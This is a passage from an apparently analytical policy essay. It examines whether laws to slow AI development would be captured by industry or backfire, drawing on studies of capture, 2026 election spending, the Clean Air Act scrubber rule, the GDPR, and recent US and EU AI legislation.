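| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers show how many interviews each channel came up in, but not how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and people name things more readily when they have a list in front of them. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had.

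Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a more alarming conclusion with a different method. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, ranging from lobbying to ignoring existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

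The results depended heavily on who had chosen the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people read each article separately, and at first they identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have reached different results.

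Their categories are also much wider than the Carpenter–Moss test. The total includes companies that break copyright law and governments that adopt an industry's way of describing an issue. A minister who says that strict rules would harm innovation may have been captured or may simply believe it. Birhane and colleagues accept that their data cannot show whether any of these mechanisms changed a rule, yet they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their study is more useful as a list of things to investigate.

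Stronger evidence that businesses change rules comes from outside AI. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on about 30 rules with the changes agencies then made. Agencies tended to change the rules in the ways businesses had asked for, but not in the ways other groups had. Some of those businesses may have been right, since they often know best where a draft won't work in practice. The rules were also mostly routine ones that few outsiders followed, and Peltzman's model predicts less business influence over a law as prominent as an AI slowdown.

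One theory of regulatory capture is that businesses overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found instead that, among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

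That makes one route to capture less likely but does not rule out others. Tran and colleagues measured what people submitted, not whether officials acted on it. A company may persuade an agency with unpublished test results or in a private meeting, and neither would show up as a citation. Trade associations, which speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, so businesses may leave the detailed argument to them.

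### Money in the 2026 elections

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. By 2026 the industry was also spending heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks led the spending on AI policy. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports, based on federal records, that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and backed candidates who wanted more government oversight of AI.

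Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These results are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

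The contest that attracted the most attention was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. A defeat like that can frighten other legislators who are thinking of sponsoring AI bills, whatever caused it.

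In November the industry's money often failed to win races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly all the statewide races. Several successful Democrats had campaigned on voters' unease about data centers. The whole country was swinging towards the Democrats, so AI may have decided few of these races. But two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and in Peltzman's model that kind of public attention means politicians lose more votes by siding with an industry.

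The evidence is mixed on whether this spending meets the intent requirement of the Carpenter–Moss test. A strategist for Leading the Future told Fox News that its candidates understood the need for a national framework on AI (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). Such a framework could preempt state laws, which means replacing them with a federal law on the same subject, but a federal law can be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaces. The campaign against Bores is clearer evidence of an intention to weaken regulation. But Anthropic was funding the other side, so it is misleading to treat the industry as having a single aim.

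In the study of 98 lobbying issues, Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the better-funded side was only slightly more likely to win. They suggested that existing policy already reflects the advantages of wealthy groups, so these groups have little reason to seek changes. AI companies are in a similar position because the United States has few binding rules on AI development, and anyone who wants a slowdown has to change that.

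### Other suspects

Ball thinks people who worry about capture by AI companies overlook the other groups that would try to use a regulator. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in the country. If Congress gave a single agency power over the most advanced AI, each group could lobby that agency for protection. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice from an AI system.

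Leicht expects a coalition for a pause to trade away the safety provisions, and Ball's argument suggests that it might get rules such as limits on AI legal advice in return. Those limits would slow the sale of AI products but would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model. This would be distortion but not capture as defined here, since lawyers are not the industry under regulation. Ball identifies a risk but does not show how large it is, because the case rests mostly on economic theory and on how professions have treated earlier competitors.

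Ball's alternative is a set of private bodies, licensed by the government, that would certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Because the certifiers would compete with each other, lobbyists would have no single body to target. But the certifiers might also compete for business by going easy on developers, and Ball includes safeguards against this. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had similar worries about the independence of AI auditors.

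People who say there is too little evidence to regulate AI yet are also suspected of serving industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) likens their argument to the calls for more research that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to put off regulation. It compares a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking with a 2024 letter against a California AI bill, and the two are hard to tell apart. It also reports that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to technology companies.

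Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Casper and colleagues themselves say that the people who want more evidence are a diverse group. The article they criticize also supports incident reporting and monitoring, although it gives regulators no specific role in either.

Casper and colleagues suggest that governments could first pass rules that produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their systems and report what goes wrong. This approach also helps to separate sincere requests for evidence from delaying tactics, because people who want more evidence have good reason to support such rules. Someone who demands evidence but opposes every rule that would produce it is probably stalling. These rules would not slow AI development by themselves, but governments would need the information to decide when to begin a conditional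 pause.

### Safeguards

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, disclosure of lobbying, and better access for civil society groups, especially before anyone has drafted a law. The suggestions are sensible, but nobody has tested them on AI policy. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure alone would restrain companies much, and many thought cultural capture almost impossible to prevent with targeted measures.

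There is better evidence about officials who leave to work for the companies they regulated. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. This suggests that limits on such moves could help. But Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) found that utility commissioners in American states with such limits were less likely to take private jobs afterwards and also had less expertise. An AI regulator with the same restrictions might depend more on what companies told it.

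Public pressure is another safeguard, because it changes how politicians weigh competing interests. Birhane and colleagues cite a review of climate activism that found strong evidence that it affects public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it affects voting and how politicians communicate. These findings don't show that activism leads to stricter rules.

Legislators can also leave a captured agency less to decide. A slowdown law could itself specify which test results would trigger a pause, so that companies could not later persuade the agency to loosen the threshold. But such a law would be more exposed to policy drift.

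## Regulation that works against its own purpose

A weakened or captured rule can still do some good. The stronger form of premise 2 is that politics makes rules work against their own aims, so a law meant to slow AI could instead speed it up. To test that claim, we need a stricter definition of "backfire", because people often apply the word to any regulation they think is bad.

Let H be the amount of harm that lawmakers want to reduce. A rule backfires only if H is higher with the rule than it would have been without it. Many bad rules do not backfire in this sense:

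- Some are merely costly. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, described petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. With a single target for the whole plant, managers could have cut pollution just as much for far less money.
- Some are weak. The limits on car exhaust in the 1970 Clean Air Act arrived years late, but cars still became much cleaner.
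- Some harm a different aim. American fuel-economy standards saved gasoline, but they also encouraged carmakers to build lighter cars. In 2002 a National Research Council committee estimated that smaller, lighter vehicles had caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in crashes in 1993, though two members dissented.

Yandle also mentions catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust but stop working if the driver uses leaded gasoline. Leaded gasoline was cheaper, so some drivers bought it and ruined their converters. He says this caused more pollution than slight changes to engines or some other plan would have. He may be right, but to show that the converter rule backfired, he would have to compare it with having no rule instead of with a better one.

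Mexico City's driving ban comes closer to working against its own purpose. From 1989 the city kept each car off the roads for one weekday a week, depending on the last digit of its license plate. Gunnar Eskeland and Tarhan Feyzioglu estimated in 1997 that total driving had gone up, because many households bought another car to get around the ban and used it on other days too. In 2008 Lucas Davis examined hourly pollution readings and found no sign that the air had improved, as well as evidence that the number of cars had grown. Davis's evidence therefore suggests that the ban was futile, while Eskeland and Feyzioglu's suggests that it was perverse.

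### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle at first thought that regulators chose wasteful rules because they didn't know enough economics. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, and prepared to teach the regulators. Many of them already knew a good deal of economics. He was more surprised to hear from companies that feared he might get rid of costly rules.

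His explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Officials also benefit, because the law is easy to administer. In general, campaigners make the moral case for a rule, and an industry that would profit from it supplies the details.

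Regulators have their own reasons to accept those details. A simple rule that treats everyone alike gives them fewer chances to make a mistake and is easier to enforce. It also keeps them out of trouble with legislators who want to protect jobs in their districts.

The theory helps explain who supports a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule will fail. Sunday closing might reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit from it. The ban on CFCs protected the ozone layer even though DuPont stood to gain from it. Yandle called his own theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The risk of failure is greatest when the industry's profit depends on a detail that undermines the campaigners' aim.

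In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want rules to protect them from competitors as the bootleggers. He may be right about some executives, but a critic who expects a slowdown law to backfire also has to identify which provision would cause that.

### The scrubber rule

The most famous such provision is in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. In *Clean coal/dirty air*, Ackerman and Hassler (1981) described the amendments as a multibillion-dollar bailout for producers of high-sulfur coal.

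Burning coal turns its sulfur into sulfur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. A 500-megawatt power plant without controls could emit about 7,700 tons of sulfur dioxide a year with low-sulfur coal and 92,000 tons with high-sulfur coal, according to *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (Thomasian, 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Low-sulfur coal came mostly from the West, while much of the coal from the Midwest and parts of the East was high in sulfur.

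In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat in the coal. Electric utilities could choose how to meet the limit. They could install scrubbers, which chemically remove sulfur dioxide from the smoke, but most chose to buy low-sulfur coal.

Producers of high-sulfur coal expected to lose customers, so they wanted a law requiring every new plant to install a scrubber. Reason's *Political Pollution* lists the miners' union, whose members were mostly in the East, among the producers' allies. The economist Robert Crandall found that votes in Congress for strict pollution controls came mainly from prosperous, slow-growing states in the Northeast and industrial Midwest. He thought these states were protecting themselves from competition with the cleaner and faster-growing West and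 South.

The environmentalists had a different reason for wanting scrubbers. Western plants could meet the 1971 limit by burning local coal without any control equipment, so the clean air around them would get dirtier as more plants opened. In Ackerman and Hassler's account, the idea of requiring scrubbers everywhere gained attention when a chapter of the Navajo tribe sued the EPA over huge power plants near Four Corners, Arizona. The Navajo lost, but environmental groups took up the idea. A Sierra Club lawyer even complained that the 1971 standard made eastern high-sulfur coal hard to sell.

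The utilities disliked scrubbers, which were expensive and unreliable, but they put most of their effort into a separate fight over development in areas with clean air. Congressional staff wrote much of the crucial language, and some of it was in a committee report that few members examined. The law Congress passed in August 1977 required the EPA to make new plants remove a percentage of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise emit.

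The EPA settled the percentage in 1979. New plants had to remove 90% and stay under the old limit of 1.2 pounds. A plant whose final emissions were below 0.6 pounds could remove less, but still had to remove at least 70%.

Suppose a utility in Ohio could buy local coal that emitted 6 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU, or pay to ship in Western coal that emitted 1.2 pounds. Under the 1971 standard, it needed a scrubber that removed 80% of the sulfur dioxide if it burned the local coal, but no scrubber if it burned the Western coal. Under the 1979 standard, it had to build a scrubber for either coal. The Western coal needed a less powerful one, which saved a little money, but the utility no longer had its main reason to pay for shipping.

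Economists at the EPA had suggested lowering the limit to 0.55 pounds and letting utilities choose how to meet it. This would have forced every plant to do some scrubbing while still rewarding those that bought cleaner coal. Environmental groups were ready to count it as a victory. But some eastern coal was too dirty to meet the lower limit even with a scrubber, so the coal producers opposed it, and this time the utilities joined them. The environmental groups (the Baptists) had partly changed their minds by then, but the coal producers (the bootleggers) still got the detail they wanted. This was not regulatory capture in the strict sense, because the utilities were the regulated industry and they had opposed mandatory scrubbers.

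### Did the rule make the air dirtier?

The charge that these standards backfired rests on the law applying them only to new plants and old ones that underwent major changes. *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that Congress thought controls were cheapest to add when a plant was expanding or changing its processes. Regulating only new models makes sense for cars, which people replace every few years, but a coal plant can run for half a century. Making new plants more expensive gives utilities more reason to keep old ones running, and old plants were often allowed to pollute far more. Ackerman and Hassler concluded that the air in some of the country's most populous areas would be worse than if the EPA had left the 1971 standard alone.

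Smith and Randle (1981), one a member of the EPA's research staff and the other a former member, disputed this in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, writing in a private capacity. They pointed out that Ackerman and Hassler had taken their figures from a draft rule that the EPA proposed in 1978 and never adopted. A computer model projected that the draft, which required nearly all plants to remove 90%, would raise the Midwest's emissions in 1995 by 171,000 tons compared with the 1971 standard, while the final rule would cut them by 186,000 tons, or 3%. The projected national cut under the final rule was 14%.

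The model's result for the Midwest depended on the price of dry scrubbing, a new technology. If it cost as much as the older wet method, Midwest emissions in the model rose slightly under the final rule too. But even under the 1978 draft, emissions across the eastern half of the country fell by 958,000 tons. The model therefore supports a claim of backfire in one region under certain assumptions. Smith and Randle had an interest in defending the EPA's work, but Ackerman and Hassler offered no comparable analysis of the rule the EPA adopted.

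They also disagreed about enforcement. Ackerman and Hassler feared that scrubbers would break down and that the EPA couldn't monitor them all, whereas an inspector could easily test a sample of coal. Smith and Randle replied that low-sulfur coal typically cost 20% more, so a utility could save money by secretly burning high-sulfur coal, and that a utility had less to gain from cheating once it had paid for a scrubber.

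Thomasian's projections for 2000 let us estimate how much old plants offset the gains from new ones. The second-to-last column is total emissions minus the new plants' emissions.

| Projected sulfur dioxide in 2000 (million tons) | New plants | All other plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the 1971 standard returned | 4.0 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Under the scrubber rule | 1.6 | 19.4 | 21.0 |

The scrubber rule cut emissions from new plants by 2.4 million tons, but other plants emitted 0.6 million tons more, which cancelled a quarter of the gain. The rule still reduced emissions overall, so it did not backfire, but it was expensive, at $2,411 for each additional ton removed. Thomasian calculated that utilities could have reached the same total for $550 a ton if new plants had been allowed to pay old ones to clean up instead.

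The high-sulfur producers also did not gain much from the scrubber rule. Thomasian expected 127 million tons of Western coal to travel east in 2000 under the rule, compared with 151 million under the 1971 standard. Western coal's share of the market kept growing despite the rule because it was cheap to mine.

These are projections, but *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) examined what 44 private utilities did from 1969 to 1983. Regulation slowed the replacement of old plants, making the utilities' equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of about 25%. However, the increase in age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Without regulation, emissions per unit of electricity would have been about 35% higher.

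That is good evidence that power plant regulation as a whole did not backfire. It is weaker evidence about mandatory scrubbers, because a coal plant took eight to twelve years to build, so few of the plants subject to the 1979 rule could have opened by 1983. A sample of 44 could also be too small to detect a modest effect of age.

More recent work supports the first half of Ackerman and Hassler's argument. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) used new data on state pollution limits and found that the exemption made old boilers less likely to close. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke argue that utilities kept exempt plants running for decades longer than legislators expected. According to NYU Law, pollution from these plants is estimated to have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

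That number supports covering old plants, but it does not show that the Clean Air Act backfired. Most of those plants existed before the law and would have polluted without it. The law backfired only if it caused more deaths by keeping old plants open than it prevented.

In 1990, Congress finally set a national cap on sulfur dioxide from power plants, including old ones, and let utilities trade the right to emit. According to the EPA (2017), the industry was highly successful at preventing pollution by sharply reducing the sulfur in its fuel. Power plants emitted about 11 million tons in 2000, roughly half of what Thomasian had projected. Much of the reduction came from switching to low-sulfur coal, which the 1977 amendments had discouraged.

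### Europe's privacy law

Critics of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that has applied since 25 May 2018. Its main aim is to protect people's personal data. To show that it backfired, a study would have to find that people ended up with less privacy than they would have had without it, but the two best-known studies measured other things.

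Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the deadline. These vendors provide services such as advertising and counting visitors, and many collect data on the people who visit. One week after the deadline, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% for visitors in the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% on a standard index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares.

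The fall in vendor use suggests that the law was working, since fewer companies were receiving visitors' data. The rise in concentration was a side effect that harmed competition. It could also have harmed privacy if Google and Facebook learned more about people as their rivals left, but the study did not measure that. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, although they persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators had watched most closely. The overall disappearance is evidence that the law's effect faded rather than that the law backfired.

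Janssen and her three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR had driven about a third of the apps out of Google's store. To estimate what users had lost, they modeled which apps people choose and when developers find it worth launching one, then compared the long-run market with and without the law. In the model, users got about a third less benefit from apps under the law.

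This would be a large loss, but the estimate depends on the model and on how much of the change in Google's store was due to the GDPR rather than other events in 2018. It also leaves out privacy benefits. Some of the apps may have disappeared because their developers could not make money without collecting data that the law now protected, and in those cases users lost an app but gained some privacy.

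The GDPR may have reduced privacy for people who didn't opt out of tracking, while increasing it for those who did. A third study, by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, used data from a company that tracked customers across many online travel sites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. This is probably because some people had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a returning visitor, and each time they looked like a new customer in the company's records. Once they could opt out altogether, these false new customers disappeared from the records, and everyone else became easier to track.

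None of the three studies shows that Europeans as a whole had less privacy because of the GDPR. The law made that outcome less likely by covering existing companies as well as new ones, and companies outside Europe if they offered services to people in the EU.

### What makes backfire likely

Rules with certain features are more likely to backfire. The evidence for this comes mostly from famous failures, which can show how rules backfire but not how often. In each case, the harm a rule prevents in one place has to be weighed against the harm it adds elsewhere.

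Exemptions for existing producers are a common source of added harm. Politics tends to create them because companies with existing plants have employees, lobbyists and a local member of Congress to defend those plants, while unbuilt plants do not. These exemptions are most dangerous when old facilities are much dirtier than new ones and can stay in use for a long time. An AI slowdown law would have the same feature if it limited new models but left companies free to keep expanding and modifying the ones they already had.

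Regulation can also push an activity to places the rules don't cover. From 2001 to 2004, the United States closed Hawaii's longline swordfish fishery because its hooks were catching sea turtles. Americans kept eating swordfish, and imports came from foreign fleets that caught more turtles per ton of fish. Gordon Rausser and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the closure led to almost 2,900 additional encounters between turtles and fishing gear.

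If a share *s* of a banned activity moves elsewhere and does *k* times as much harm per unit there, the ban increases total harm when *s* × *k* is greater than 1. For example, if foreign boats caught four times as many turtles per ton of fish, the closure would backfire once they replaced more than a quarter of Hawaii's catch. AI development could also move elsewhere if a slowdown law applied only to companies and data centers in one country.

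Another danger is regulating something measurable instead of the real aim. The scrubber rule regulated the percentage of sulfur dioxide that a plant removed, but people breathe what the plant still emits. A plant whose coal produced 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu would have broken the rule by removing 60% and emitting 0.48 pounds, while a plant whose coal produced 6 pounds would have complied by removing 90% and emitting 0.6 pounds.

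Money makes this problem worse. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, some factories could earn credits by destroying waste gases that strongly warm the climate. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that plants in Russia had increased their output of these gases to record levels once they could earn credits for destroying them. Buyers could then use the credits to justify their own emissions. An AI slowdown law would probably use the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a measurable substitute for how dangerous the model is.

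Any of these mistakes does more damage if nobody can correct it. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to review its standards for new power plants every four years, but that review could not end the exemption for old plants, and Congress took 13 years to bring those plants under a national cap. A revision clause is useful only if it covers the part of the law that turns out to be wrong. An AI slowdown law would have the same weakness if only a new act of Congress could change its thresholds and exemptions.

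## What became of AI safety proposals between 2024 and 2026

American legislators began writing laws for the most capable AI models in 2024, so we can now check the first two premises against AI law itself. Most of these bills required companies to plan for disasters, report accidents and let outsiders check their work, which would not have slowed AI development. But the bills had to get past the same companies and veto points that a slowdown law would, and two of the earliest would have banned the release of models that were too dangerous.

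### California's two bills

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number few if any models had reached at the time. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

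OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill, as did some of California's Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them in August 2024. Wiener dropped the proposed state agency that would have overseen developers, and agreed that the attorney general could seek penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

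One of Newsom's stated objections was that the bill was too narrow because it judged models by their size and cost, when a small, specialized model could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended that companies disclose more, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to outside assessment. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based largely on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

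SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it relies on size at least as much as the bill Newsom rejected. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

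SB 53 leaves out the earlier proposal's ban on dangerous releases, shutdown requirement and audits. One draft would have brought audits back starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for the large companies the law covers.

The companies clearly wanted a weaker law and worked to get one, which meets part of the Carpenter–Moss test for capture. It is harder to show that they caused the whole change, because the academics gave Newsom an independent case for a law based on disclosure. But the academics had also favored outside assessment, so lobbying is a likelier explanation for the missing audits than for the other changes.

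### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept the most contested part of SB 1047, a ban on large developers releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

A governor of New York can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it soon afterwards. Legislators usually agree because they expect a veto if they refuse. Governor Kathy Hochul used this leverage in December 2025, after technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and the amended text is close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter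 than California's, and the state's financial regulator will have a new office to oversee AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires annual audits, a requirement that California had dropped and New York's law does not have. Illinois lawmakers passed the bill the month before the Washington Examiner published *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which covers a federal draft released in June 2026.

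Illinois may have benefited from its timing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at attacking computer systems. New evidence of danger also helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol. But Illinois voted only weeks after the announcement, and legislators may already have settled on audits.

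### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. European business leaders publicly asked for a delay. Their reasons were partly commercial, but the bodies writing the technical standards were also late, so companies would have had to meet the duties without agreed guidance.

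The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The resulting law delays most of the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027. It delays the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

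The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind a slowdown would concern, stayed on schedule. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. None of the three American state laws includes that last power. The omnibus therefore did narrow the Act, but mostly for hiring and lending software, with little effect on the most capable models.

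### A company pledge and a White House accord

Companies can narrow their own promises without any action by a legislature. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while the others continued. The new policy adds published roadmaps for safety work and regular reports on risk.

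This pledge shows how a voluntary pause can give way under competition, which is one of the main reasons advocates give for wanting a law. It provides little evidence about what legislatures do to proposals, because it was weakened without lobbyists or committee chairs intervening.

The September 2026 proposals to slow AI progress, including Amodei's three steps, changed within weeks. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord omits Amodei's limit on the pace of progress and cannot be enforced in court.

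The accord's title does not refer to superintelligence as the Sanders bill defines it. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that American documents would use "super" in place of "artificial" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to Common Dreams. In the same speech he promised to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He was therefore very unlikely to sign an agreement that limited the pace of development, though the companies could still have agreed on a limit among themselves.

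### The White House and the states

State legislators have also faced opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.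 The lawsuits may have sped up the rewrite, but Polis had disliked parts of the original law since he signed it.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the senate. Sponsoring it did not appear to hurt Fiefia politically. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

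Pressure from the federal government or industry sometimes fails. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto.

### The federal bill

The longest fight in Congress has been over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The companies that wanted a single set of national rules then needed a bill that offered something in return for preemption.

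Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems. In return, the bill would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it.

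Many safety advocates thought the draft gave up too much by preempting state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to get state measures struck down in court. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but he judged it "net-negative as written" because the preemption was so sweeping. His view is close to premise 3, since he thought one clause could make a well-designed safety law do more harm than good. He still wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it.

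Obernolte and Trahan changed it within seven weeks. They also divided the package into separate bills, because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Officials in Bowen's model improved their chances by bundling agreements, but here the sponsors did better by splitting the package. Even so, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills the Science Committee passed in July had reached the House floor by mid-September.

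The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The duties rise with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
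- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously.

The bill also contains a conditional pause. If the Secretary of Commerce found in writing that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. He could renew a final order only if he found again that the model presented such a risk, and the company could challenge him in court. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

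Two details would limit the bill's reach. The outside assessors would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that enormous benefits justify a considerable risk. A fixed limit on risk, such as the one the AI Futures Project considers ideal, would not allow that trade. The summary also describes a government power to raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but none to lower them. Without that power, only Congress could extend the law to smaller models, which would expose it to policy drift.

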